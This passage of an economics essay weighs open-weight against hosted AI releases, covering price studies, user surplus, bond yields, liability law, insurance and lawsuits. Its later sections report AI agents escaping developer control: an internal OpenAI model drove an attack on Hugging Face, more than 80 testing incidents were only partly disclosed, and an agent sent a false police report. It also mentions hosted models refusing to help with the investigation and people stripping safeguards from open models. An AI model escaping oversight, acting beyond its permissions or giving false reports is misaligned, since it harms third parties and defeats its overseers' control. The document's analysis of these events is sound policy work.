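The price saving and the rise in user surplus are the same $8,000, so an analyst who adds them together counts the gain twice, as $16,000. The $3,000 from the contract checker may also be counted twice. If the firm would pay $15,000 for a model partly because it can build such tools, its surplus already includes the $3,000. The $3,000 is an extra gain only if the firm could build the checker with the open model but not with the hosted one.

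New products have no earlier price to compare with, so economists assume one just high enough that nobody would have bought the product. They call this the reservation price. Slides published by ESCoE (2025), a British research centre for economic statistics, describe how to use reservation prices to include new and free goods in growth figures. The gain is the surplus people get when the price falls from the reservation price to the actual price, so it overlaps with any other measure of their surplus.

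Estimates based on replacement cost are the largest. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou value widely used open-source software at either $4.15 billion or $8.8 trillion (quoted in Willison 2025). The smaller figure is the cost of writing all of it once, and the larger is the cost if every company that uses it had to write its own, as The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains. The researchers counted lines of code, estimated the hours needed to write them and multiplied by wages. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion for the smaller figure, depending on the assumptions used.

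The $8.8 trillion figure overstates what companies would lose without open-source software, because it assumes that each company would write its own replacement. If Linux vanished, a few firms would write a substitute and sell copies, and the others would buy one or manage without. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with open weights. If 1,000 firms downloaded the model in the example, an analyst could multiply $100 million by 1,000 and report a $100 billion benefit, though hardly any of those firms would have trained a model themselves.

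### Prices on OpenRouter

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of price savings. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. The paper combines each model's usage and price from May to September 2025 with its benchmark scores. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for this kind of access, and the data leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines.

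| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | About 80% | About 20% |
| Share of revenue | About 96% | About 4% |
| Average price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Score on graduate-level science questions, relative to closed models | 100% | 89.6% |

Open models were also catching up faster. On the same science test, GPQA, they took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

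Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones, which makes closed models about eight times as expensive, or roughly 700% more. Eastwood misstates this at one point in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, a summary for MIT Sloan, writing that closed models cost 87% more. Nagle and Yue also give a ratio of about six, but that is an average over the whole study, while the two prices are for the summer.

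*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%.

Customers may have good reason to pay so much more, because a small difference in reliability grows over a long task. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time and the second only 36%. This would fit *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which found that closed models are used for high-value tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume ones. An essay from Interconnects likewise attributes the success of closed models to agents that do high-end knowledge work.

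Open models' share of use has grown a lot since then. On a similar service run by Vercel, a cloud company, their share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* puts their July share at 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, which implies that a closed token still cost about six times as much as an open one. On OpenRouter, 69.1% of the tokens from named models in one week came from open-weight models, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* by the investor Tunguz (2026).

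### Testing the $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would save by switching from closed models to better, cheaper open ones. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. If they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's use moved to it and counted the price difference as savings. The open model Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00.

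In the middle case, switching cut total spending by 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied that percentage to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, and estimated unrealised savings of $24.8 billion a year. Their estimates ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, depending on how they chose the open model and sized the market.

The total depends heavily on the size of the market. The $35.1 billion figure is extrapolated from the $8.6 billion spent in the first half of 2025, on the assumption that spending kept growing exponentially. If customers had spent only as much in the second half as in the first, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the savings about $12 billion.

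The calculation also assumes that customers lose nothing by switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that benchmarks may miss qualities that matter at work, that rewriting software for a new model costs money, and that a large provider offers someone to hold responsible if things go wrong. A customer who pays more for these reasons wouldn't be better off with the cheaper model. If good reasons account for three-quarters of the $24.8 billion, the real loss from not switching is $6.2 billion. Nagle thinks some customers are mistaken, for example in believing that an open model would make their data public. He is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The rapid growth of open models in 2026 suggests that inertia explained part of the gap, although some of that growth must be due to better open models.

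Openness does not account for all of the savings, because some customers in the study were using old closed models when newer closed ones were also better and cheaper.

Nagle and Yue therefore ran the calculation in reverse, which is more useful for judging releases. They estimated how much more the users of open models would have paid if those models hadn't existed and they had moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The difference was between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the unrealised savings. This is probably too low, because closed models might have cost more without open competitors, and because the data omit people who run their own copies. Even so, it is closer than the unrealised savings to what open release had saved its users. One more release would save them even less, since they can already choose among many open models.

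### When a saving is only a transfer

A saving for users isn't always a gain for society. Suppose a developer charges $2 for a task that costs $0.50 to run, and users buy 100 tasks. Another developer then publishes equivalent weights, competing hosts push the price down to $0.50, and users buy 160 tasks.

Users save $150 on the first 100 tasks, but the original developer loses the same amount in profit, so there is no net gain on those tasks. The net gain comes from the 60 new tasks, each worth between $0.50 and $2 to users. If those values are spread evenly, the average task is worth $1.25 and costs $0.50 to run, so users gain $0.75 per task, or $45 in total.

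The result changes if the closed model was expensive to run. The right-hand column shows the case where it costs $1.50 to run, so the open model also saves chips and electricity.

| | Closed model costs $0.50 to run | Closed model costs $1.50 to run |
|---|---|---|
| Users' saving on the first 100 tasks | $150 | $150 |
| Users' gain from 60 new tasks | $45 | $45 |
| Developer's lost profit | −$150 | −$50 |
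| Society's gain | $45 | $145 |

Nagle and Yue think that competition explains most of the price difference between open and closed models, which would put the real market nearer the left-hand column. But they don't observe what closed models cost to run, so nobody can say how much of their $24.8 billion would be a transfer. They also hold the amount of use fixed, so their estimate leaves out the gain from new tasks.

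That gain depends on how strongly people respond to price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. If use kept rising in proportion as the price fell from $2 to $0.50, users would buy 400 tasks instead of 160, and society's gain in the left-hand column would be $127 instead of $45. But the estimate relies on price differences between hosts of the same model, so some of the extra use probably came from customers switching hosts.

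OpenRouter's recent growth gives a rough illustration. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that after March 2026 the number of tokens nearly tripled while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Lower prices can't explain all of the increase, because the site was attracting customers anyway and models that write longer answers use more tokens for the same job.

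### The price of an answer

The price per token is a poor guide to what a customer will pay for a finished piece of work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running several models through the same tests. Moonshot charged half as much as OpenAI per output token, but its model, Kimi K3, used many tokens.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full set of tests |
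|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Open weights do not always mean a large saving. Kimi K3, the most capable open model of that summer, cost only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher, and almost four times as much as Grok 4.5, a closed model that was slightly less capable. It was also the slowest of the five.

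Cheaper models may also give worse answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. The main test had 1,586 questions based on American guidelines, such as which of several permitted treatments suits a patient or what further information a doctor needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, answering 37.2% of the questions correctly, and cost $20.68 to run. The open-weight GLM-5.1 came second, with 32.5% correct, and cost $3.73.

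Claude cost five and a half times as much as GLM-5.1 and answered about 75 more questions correctly. Each extra correct answer therefore cost about 23 cents, or less if the bills also cover the study's other 419 questions. GLM-5.1 gives more correct answers per dollar, but a hospital needs to compare the 23 cents with the cost of a doctor's time. Zhang and colleagues allowed about two minutes for an oncologist to review each answer, which costs much more than 23 cents. If a doctor has to correct every mistake, Claude is the better buy for these questions.

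On the other 419 questions, which described individual patients with bowel cancer, GLM-5.1 was both cheaper and better, scoring 0.338 against Claude's 0.280. The correct answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done, which was often unusual, so the result may be weak evidence about routine care. Neither model is good enough to decide on treatment on its own. All nine models failed on 42% of the questions.

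The study also found poor value among both closed and open models. GPT-5.5 was the most expensive model, at $38.60, but came sixth on the guideline questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than half as much per token as GLM-5.1, but its total bill was $10.29, nearly three times GLM-5.1's, and it scored lower.

### What hosted chatbots are worth to their users

Sales figures and price savings don't capture what people gain from using a free chatbot. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured this gain by asking Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate the average payment users would need.

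In March 2026 the average surplus was $124.50 a month per user. Across 115 million American adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. That is about twelve times the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid the main providers in 2025. Most of the American users rely on hosted services, and 81% use ChatGPT, so closed release has given the public a very large benefit.

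Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a total of $183 billion in July 2026, based on a newer survey. All the growth since March came from additional users, because the average value per person fell slightly.

The typical user gains much less than the average. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total for March would be only $16 billion. The average is much higher because about 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count each of these people at $500, so they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. If the seven offers were spread evenly among the 1,908 respondents, only about 33 people refused $500, and nearly half of the $172 billion depends on their answers. Some of them may have needed far more than $500, which would make the total too low. Others may have refused because nobody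 was really going to pay them.

The $172 billion is also the value of all AI tools combined. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and might hardly notice, so the value of one company's decision to host a model is much smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools didn't value AI more than people who used one, perhaps because the tools are close substitutes.

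Adding Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion to this figure, or subtracting it, would be a mistake, because theirs is a possible saving for buyers of API access worldwide and this is a gain that American adults already enjoy. The two may also overlap, because nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, and their employers may count the same benefit.

### What bond markets made of the releases

Investors have a strong reason to think about how AI will affect the economy, and their trades may reveal what they expect. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied US government bond yields (the annual returns buyers receive) around 23 open and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and 2025. An earlier study of mostly closed models had found that yields fell around releases.

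Björkegren measured how yields on 30-year bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Relative to their trend, yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a yield of 4.25% would fall to about 4.1% or rise to about 4.4%. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the movements roughly cancelled out.

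One reading is that investors expect open models to do more for economic growth. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. But people who expect a catastrophe also have less reason to save. The rise in yields could therefore mean that investors think open models are more beneficial or more dangerous, which would go on opposite sides of a cost-benefit account. Björkegren also suggests that open models may lead a wider range of firms to borrow money to build on them. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved only a little more than half as much, so some of the change probably reflects expectations about inflation.

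The evidence for a difference between open and closed releases is stronger than the evidence for a rise around open ones, which in some of Björkegren's tests wasn't clearly distinguishable from the trend. The difference didn't depend on any single release, and the models' performance and country of origin didn't explain it. But 47 releases is a small sample, many of the periods studied overlap, and other news may have moved the market on the same dates. The study is reasonable evidence that investors see open and closed releases differently, but it doesn't establish a dollar value for either.

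### Benefits without a price

All these estimates leave out things that matter to a release decision. Nagle and Yue count only what customers save by using a model directly. They exclude the value of fine-tuning it and of what other developers learn from it, which they think could be larger than anything they measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out harms such as addiction and the loss of expertise, as well as any effect on the pace of scientific discovery. None of the estimates includes the benefits to safety research or the wider distribution of power that supporters of open release care about most.

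Some of the missing benefits could be priced. Just as chatbot users did, a hospital could say how much it would need to be paid each year to give up running a model on its own machines. Protection against losing access resembles insurance. If a month without its model would cost a company $1 million, and there is a 2% chance each year that a provider or a government will cut it off, a copy it can always run is worth about $20,000 a year. But nobody has a good estimate of the chance of being cut off.

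Other benefits are harder to price because they go to people who will never use the model, such as patients who gain from a discovery or citizens of a country where no single company controls the technology. A survey of users would miss these benefits. Competition, privacy and local control shifted Commey's baseline towards safeguarded open weights, but the price studies measure only part of the value of competition and leave out the other two.

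## Who captures the gains and who pays for misuse

A developer's net benefit from its model excludes what other people gain and part of the harm they suffer. Commey writes the developer's net benefit as π − χJ, where π is the developer's profit, J is the expected harm and χ is the share of that harm the developer has to pay for. A simple version of society's net benefit is π + S − J, where S is user surplus.

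The two accounts can favour different choices. In these invented cases, the developer expects to pay for 10% of the harm.

| | A risky release | Open weights | Hosting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| User surplus | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Harm to third parties | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| **Society's total** | −10 | 75 | 65 |
| Developer's total, paying 10% of the harm | 42 | 2 | 49.5 |
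| Developer's total, paying all of it | −30 | −25 | 45 |

The alternative to the risky release is no release, which is worth nothing to anyone. The developer expects a profit of 50 and a bill of 8, so it releases the model even though society loses 10. The other two columns show a developer choosing between open weights and hosting. Society would gain 75 from open weights and 65 from hosting, but the developer would earn only 5 from open weights instead of 50, so it hosts the model.

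### What full liability corrects

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose 30 on the risky release and drop it. The same rule wouldn't correct the choice between open weights and hosting. The developer would prefer hosting by 70 instead of 47.5, because it would pay for all the extra harm of open weights and still earn nothing from the 100 that users gain.

Society's account minus the developer's is S − (1 − χ)J, which is the users' gain minus the harm the developer does not pay for. When this difference is positive, the developer undervalues the release. Under full liability the second term is zero, so the developer always undervalues a release by the amount its users gain.

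Full liability can therefore also block good releases. Suppose a release would bring a profit of 20, a user surplus of 60 and harm of 40. Society would gain 40, but a fully liable developer would lose 20. The developer would release the model only if it were liable for less than 50% of the harm. Stopping the risky release in the table requires a share above 62.5%, so no single share leads to the right decision in both cases. A share of 55% would block the good release and allow the risky one.

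A government could pay the developer to publish. In the table, the subsidy would have to be a little over 47.5, or a little over 70 under full liability. The subsidy itself only transfers money, but the taxes that fund it discourage some useful work. If that loss is 20 cents for each dollar raised, a subsidy of 47.5 would cost society 9.5 of the 10 it gains from open weights, and a subsidy of 70 would cost it 14, more than the entire gain. A licence that charges large hosts, as Kimi K3's does, may be a cheaper way to let a developer keep some of the value it creates.

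### Why developers open or close a model

Subscription income is the most obvious reason to host a model rather than release its weights. Commey adds that hosting protects a company's usage data, its customers' dependence on it and its control over products that others build on the model. The company keeps these benefits even if withholding the weights gives defenders no extra time. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public. Publishing its best model would put much of that at risk.

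*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how this income changes with the AI model's quality. It describes a game between a developer and a specialist, such as a firm that adapts general models for hospitals.

1. The two bargain over how to divide the revenue.
2. The developer chooses how open the model will be, from almost fully closed to fully open.
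3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, which costs it less if the model is more open.

When a developer releases a model more openly, it loses its share of the revenue, though a gain in reputation partly makes up for the loss. The specialist takes on the expense of running the model, but the developer has to spend more on documentation and safety work.

The figures below come from putting invented inputs into the paper's equations. Revenue equals the model's final performance. The developer gets half the revenue from a hosted model, running costs are a tenth of revenue, and the reputation from a fully open model is worth half the revenue the model generates.

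| | Weak model (initial performance 0.1) | Strong model (initial performance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if hosted | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Developer's payoff if hosted | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Revenue if fully open | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Developer's payoff if fully open | 0.175 | −0.275 |

The specialist can add 0.45 to either model if it is open. That multiplies the weak model's revenue by more than five but raises the strong model's by less than half, so the developer opens the weak model and hosts the strong one. Qiu and colleagues see the same pattern at companies like Google, which releases less capable open models alongside its closed ones.

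The result depends on Qiu and colleagues' assumption that the cost of documenting and releasing a model rises in proportion to its performance, so the strong model costs ten times as much to publish as the weak one. If both cost 0.1, the developer would get 0.625 from opening the strong model and would open it too. Safety work probably costs more for a stronger model, but not necessarily ten times as much.

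Regulators can influence how openly a developer releases a model by penalizing closed developers or exempting open ones from a duty. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, unless the developer makes money from them. In the example, suppose only fully open models escape the penalty. A penalty above 0.40 makes hosting the strong model unprofitable, but publishing it would still lose money, so the developer releases nothing. If half-open models were also exempt, the developer would earn about 0.03 from releasing one and would choose to do so once the penalty passed 0.37. A high penalty combined with a strict definition of openness can therefore reduce access.

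A company may also publish the weights of even a strong model to take customers from a rival, or to make its own way of building AI applications the standard. Meta argued for Llama partly on these grounds. According to Commey, it told businesses that they could run Llama 3.1 for roughly half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that a widely used family of models would benefit Meta as well. Profit taken from a rival is a transfer, though, so if 30 of the 50 gained in the risky release came out of a competitor's earnings, society would lose 40 instead of 10.

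Drawing in outside developers can pay off later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate how much of the return comes at once and how much comes from future models. In their model, outside developers compare the quality, openness and running cost of each model, and the share that picks model *j* is

e^(Dⱼ) / (1 + Σ e^(Dₖ))

Here Dⱼ is the model's overall score, the sum covers every model on offer, and the 1 stands for using none of them. If two models both score 0, each attracts a third of developers. If opening one model raises its score to 0.5, its share rises to 45% and the rival's falls to 27%. The owner then learns from what people build and uses that to improve its next model.

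Jamison and Yu's preliminary estimates put the immediate benefits of openness at less than half of its immediate costs. A company that gives up 10 by opening a model would get back less than 5 immediately and need later benefits to break even. If those benefits came after two years and the company discounted the future at 20% a year, they would have to exceed 7.2.

The study infers this later value instead of observing it. It assumes that each company chose the degree of openness that suited it best, and attributes whatever immediate returns can't explain to future benefits. But a wish to weaken a rival or please a government could also explain that remainder. The study is therefore better evidence that openness rarely pays quickly than that companies choose it to learn from outsiders.

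A shortage of chips can also make openness attractive. Suppose a developer can serve 1 million requests a day but would receive 5 million. If it published the weights, cloud companies could serve the other 4 million, and the developer could put more of its own chips into training. It would lose less subscription income than a company with spare chips, because it couldn't have served most of those requests anyway.

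Chinese developers seem to fit this description. Commey notes that the US still required export licences for many advanced chips as of July 2026, but that these controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. A company in Beijing can therefore reach American users through American data centres. The Chinese government also encourages international open-source communities, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the only reason Chinese developers publish their weights.

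### Where the bill goes

The direct victim of a model's misuse pays first, but the largest share of the cost may fall on people the attacker never targeted. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and cause $10 million of damage. Another 500 hospitals use the same software, and each spends $30,000 on checks and repairs, for a total of $15 million. The developer has to pay for a tenth of the direct damage, or $1 million.

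| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The hospital that was attacked | $3 million |
| Its insurer | $6 million |
| The other 500 hospitals | $15 million |
| The developer | $1 million |

The developer pays 10% of the visible damage but only 4% of the total. If the hospitals are public, taxpayers cover most of the rest. The insurer will probably recover some of its loss through higher premiums. Some of the $15 million is well spent, because the repairs also protect those hospitals against other attackers, but the hospitals had no say in the release that made the work urgent.

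Real cases follow the same pattern. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Under Project Glasswing, volunteers did much of the repair work, and taxpayers support part of it through Gold Eagle.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance normally spreads losses like these, but many insurers are adding AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and to professional policies, which cover mistakes in paid work. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns that most businesses haven't checked whether they are still covered. In the hospital example, an exclusion in the hospital's own policy would raise its loss from $3 million to $9 million.

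Many insurance policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims, because insurers have no common standard. A victim might then wait years to find out who will pay.

In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that few companies have bought separate AI cover. She has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell evidence about AI risk to underwriters. But the trade press had already reported the same trend in August, when *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude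 AI risk.

Developers' own insurance has limits too. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe involving advanced AI could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurance didn't fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit. OpenAI's cyber programme, by contrast, makes business customers cover some of OpenAI's losses without a cap.

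A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance allow, which weakens even the strictest liability. In the first section's example, open weights brought a 2% chance of an attack causing 3,000 in harm, an expected harm of 60. A fully liable developer with assets of 500 and no insurance would lose at most 500, so its expected payment is 10, a sixth of the expected harm. A richer company under the same law would pay more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. That is enough for most accidents but not for the worst ones people worry about.

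Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap by making the developer pay for the risk in advance through premiums. It would work only if insurers were willing to sell enough cover and knew how to price it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to help a market develop. If a government went further and promised to pay for the largest losses, the developer would again have less reason to prevent them, and taxpayers would carry the risk.

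Investors learn about only part of the danger, because the harm that matters to them is harm the company might have to pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

### Who is liable for which model

In the US, someone harmed by a hosted model can try several legal claims against its developer. Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes claims of negligence (a lack of reasonable care), strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness) and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants Altman to be personally liable, and the risk of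 personal liability gives managers a stronger reason to be careful than risking only the company's money.

In another case, the user's alleged victim is suing OpenAI. The woman, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also wants a court to order changes to the service, because she fears what will happen when he regains access. OpenAI could make those changes only because it hosts the model.

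When someone has altered an open model, it is harder to determine who caused the harm. Suppose one person downloads a model, trains away its refusals and publishes the result, and a stranger uses that version to commit fraud. The victim has more people to blame than if the stranger had used a hosted model, but may find it harder to collect damages from any of them.

| Possible defendant | Harm through a hosted model | Harm through an altered open model |
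|---|---|---|
| The person who misused it | Liable, and the host's records may identify them | Liable, but often hard to identify |
| The person who removed the safeguards | Usually the same person, if they tricked the service | Possibly liable, but perhaps anonymous or abroad |
| The company running the model | Usually the developer | A cloud company, or nobody if it ran on the criminal's own machine |
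| The original developer | The natural target, because it controlled the service | Can argue that other people's actions caused the harm |

The victim could reply that the developer should have foreseen the alteration, since it is well known that people remove safeguards from open models. Tests that a developer ran itself could count for or against the developer. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it as an attacker would, which shows care, but the results also show what OpenAI knew. If courts treat such results mainly as proof that the developer foresaw the risk, developers will have a reason to test less.

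No American court seems to have settled yet whether developers are liable for altered versions of their open models. Brooks lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states that have sought to define or widen developers' liability when third parties misuse or modify their models. A developer can't choose which state's rules apply by choosing where to publish, because open weights are available in all of them.

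The EU has more detailed rules, but they leave gaps in who is responsible. Its new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the new version. This rule works for claims against a company that sells an adapted model, but it helps little when someone posts one anonymously.

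The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer's model would probably be exempt, but a model whose weights a company publishes to support its paid services might not be. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. A patient injured by a defective medical model could claim, but a business whose servers were attacked would need another legal route.

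The AI Act imposes duties on developers but doesn't compensate victims. Its open-source exemption doesn't remove the main safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests uses far less, so the most dangerous change a person can make to an open model may not trigger the rule, although the person could still break other laws.

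### California's suit over an unreleased model

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. Because the main driver of the attack was an internal-only model, the case tests whether a developer can be liable for harm from a model it didn't release.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's experiments are a public nuisance, meaning that they interfere with rights the whole community shares.

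The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It alleges that OpenAI includes safeguards in its public models but removes or omits them during experiments, and that the company missed earlier signs of agents escaping. OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also objects to making the public pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. The 500 hospitals could make the same complaint.

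OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Victims can't sue a developer if they don't know its agents were responsible, so developers bear less of the harm when incidents stay secret.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's response that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. In a private suit from the same month, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations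 accuse not only OpenAI but also Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX of similar failures. Their examples include an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI may look less careless beside rivals with the same problem, but the tests are no safer for outsiders.

California is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation by both defendants for each of a million people OpenAI had misled, they would total $5 billion. Profits are harder to calculate because nobody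 paid to use the research model.

None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face, where the agents reached five customer datasets. The company would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of its investigation. A suit can therefore make a developer pay without compensating the victims, though it improves the developer's incentives either way.

The two claims would affect other developers differently if they succeeded. The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI had promised, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising less. The nuisance claim concerns what the company did, so a victory would make developers consider the harm from internal models when making decisions. They could no longer expect to avoid liability by not releasing a model.

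Neither result would settle much about open weights, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no customer or stranger acted between its decision and the attack. If someone else altered an open model, its developer could argue that at least one other person was responsible.

### Does uncertain liability fall hardest on open developers?

Brooks argues that a vague duty of "reasonable care" is harder on developers that publish weights than on those that host their models. A host can adjust its controls if a court or regulator objects, but a developer that has published its weights can't, and it may face claims for as long as people use the copies. Brooks adds that the industry customs courts might consult come mainly from closed companies. An open developer could therefore fail a standard based on controls it doesn't have.

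Some laws exempt models that are cheap or use little computing power. Brooks objects that these exemptions end near the frontier, where developers face "uncertain and indeterminate liability, with no clear path to compliance". Small open models remain legal and common, but the strongest ones become too risky to publish.

The open-weights example from the start of this section supports part of his argument, because it shows that legal uncertainty can make publishing the weights unprofitable while barely affecting hosting. A developer might think a court is equally likely to make it pay for all of the harm or none of it. If it publishes, it expects to pay 15 against a profit of 5, so it expects to lose 10. If it hosts, it expects to pay 2.5 out of a profit of 50 and keep 47.5.

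One reply is that the open developer should pay more because it creates more risk. In the example, open weights cause six times as much harm as hosting. Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, and that access restrictions have measurably reduced risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Charging open and closed developers the same amount would make the closed ones pay for harm they had prevented.

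Clearer law wouldn't be enough to make the release profitable either. With a profit of 5 and expected harm of 30, the developer loses money if it is certain to bear more than a sixth of the harm, mainly because it earns so little of the 100 that users gain. Brooks's conclusion is therefore stronger than his explanation of it. Even full liability under a perfectly predictable rule would discourage open weights more than hosting, because open developers give away more of the value they create.

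Users can have a free model without leaving victims uncompensated. The people who gain could contribute instead, perhaps through a levy on companies that earn large sums from hosting open models. In the example, the levy would have to raise 30, out of benefits worth more than three times as much.

Brooks would also share responsibility with others who can prevent harm, such as banks that block suspicious payments and companies that sell the materials for dangerous weapons. Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. If a DNA supplier could prevent an attack by spending $1 million on screening, withholding a model worth $75 million to society to prevent the same attack would be wasteful. But this argument depends on how well the supplier screens, and a developer that publishes weights has to decide before it knows whether every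 supplier in the world has installed screening.

Liability law is also biased against openness, because it holds people responsible for causing harm but seldom for withholding help. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage its agents did in July. It would have a much weaker claim against the companies whose hosted models refused to help with the investigation, even if those refusals had let the damage spread.

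## What a fair account of a release would contain

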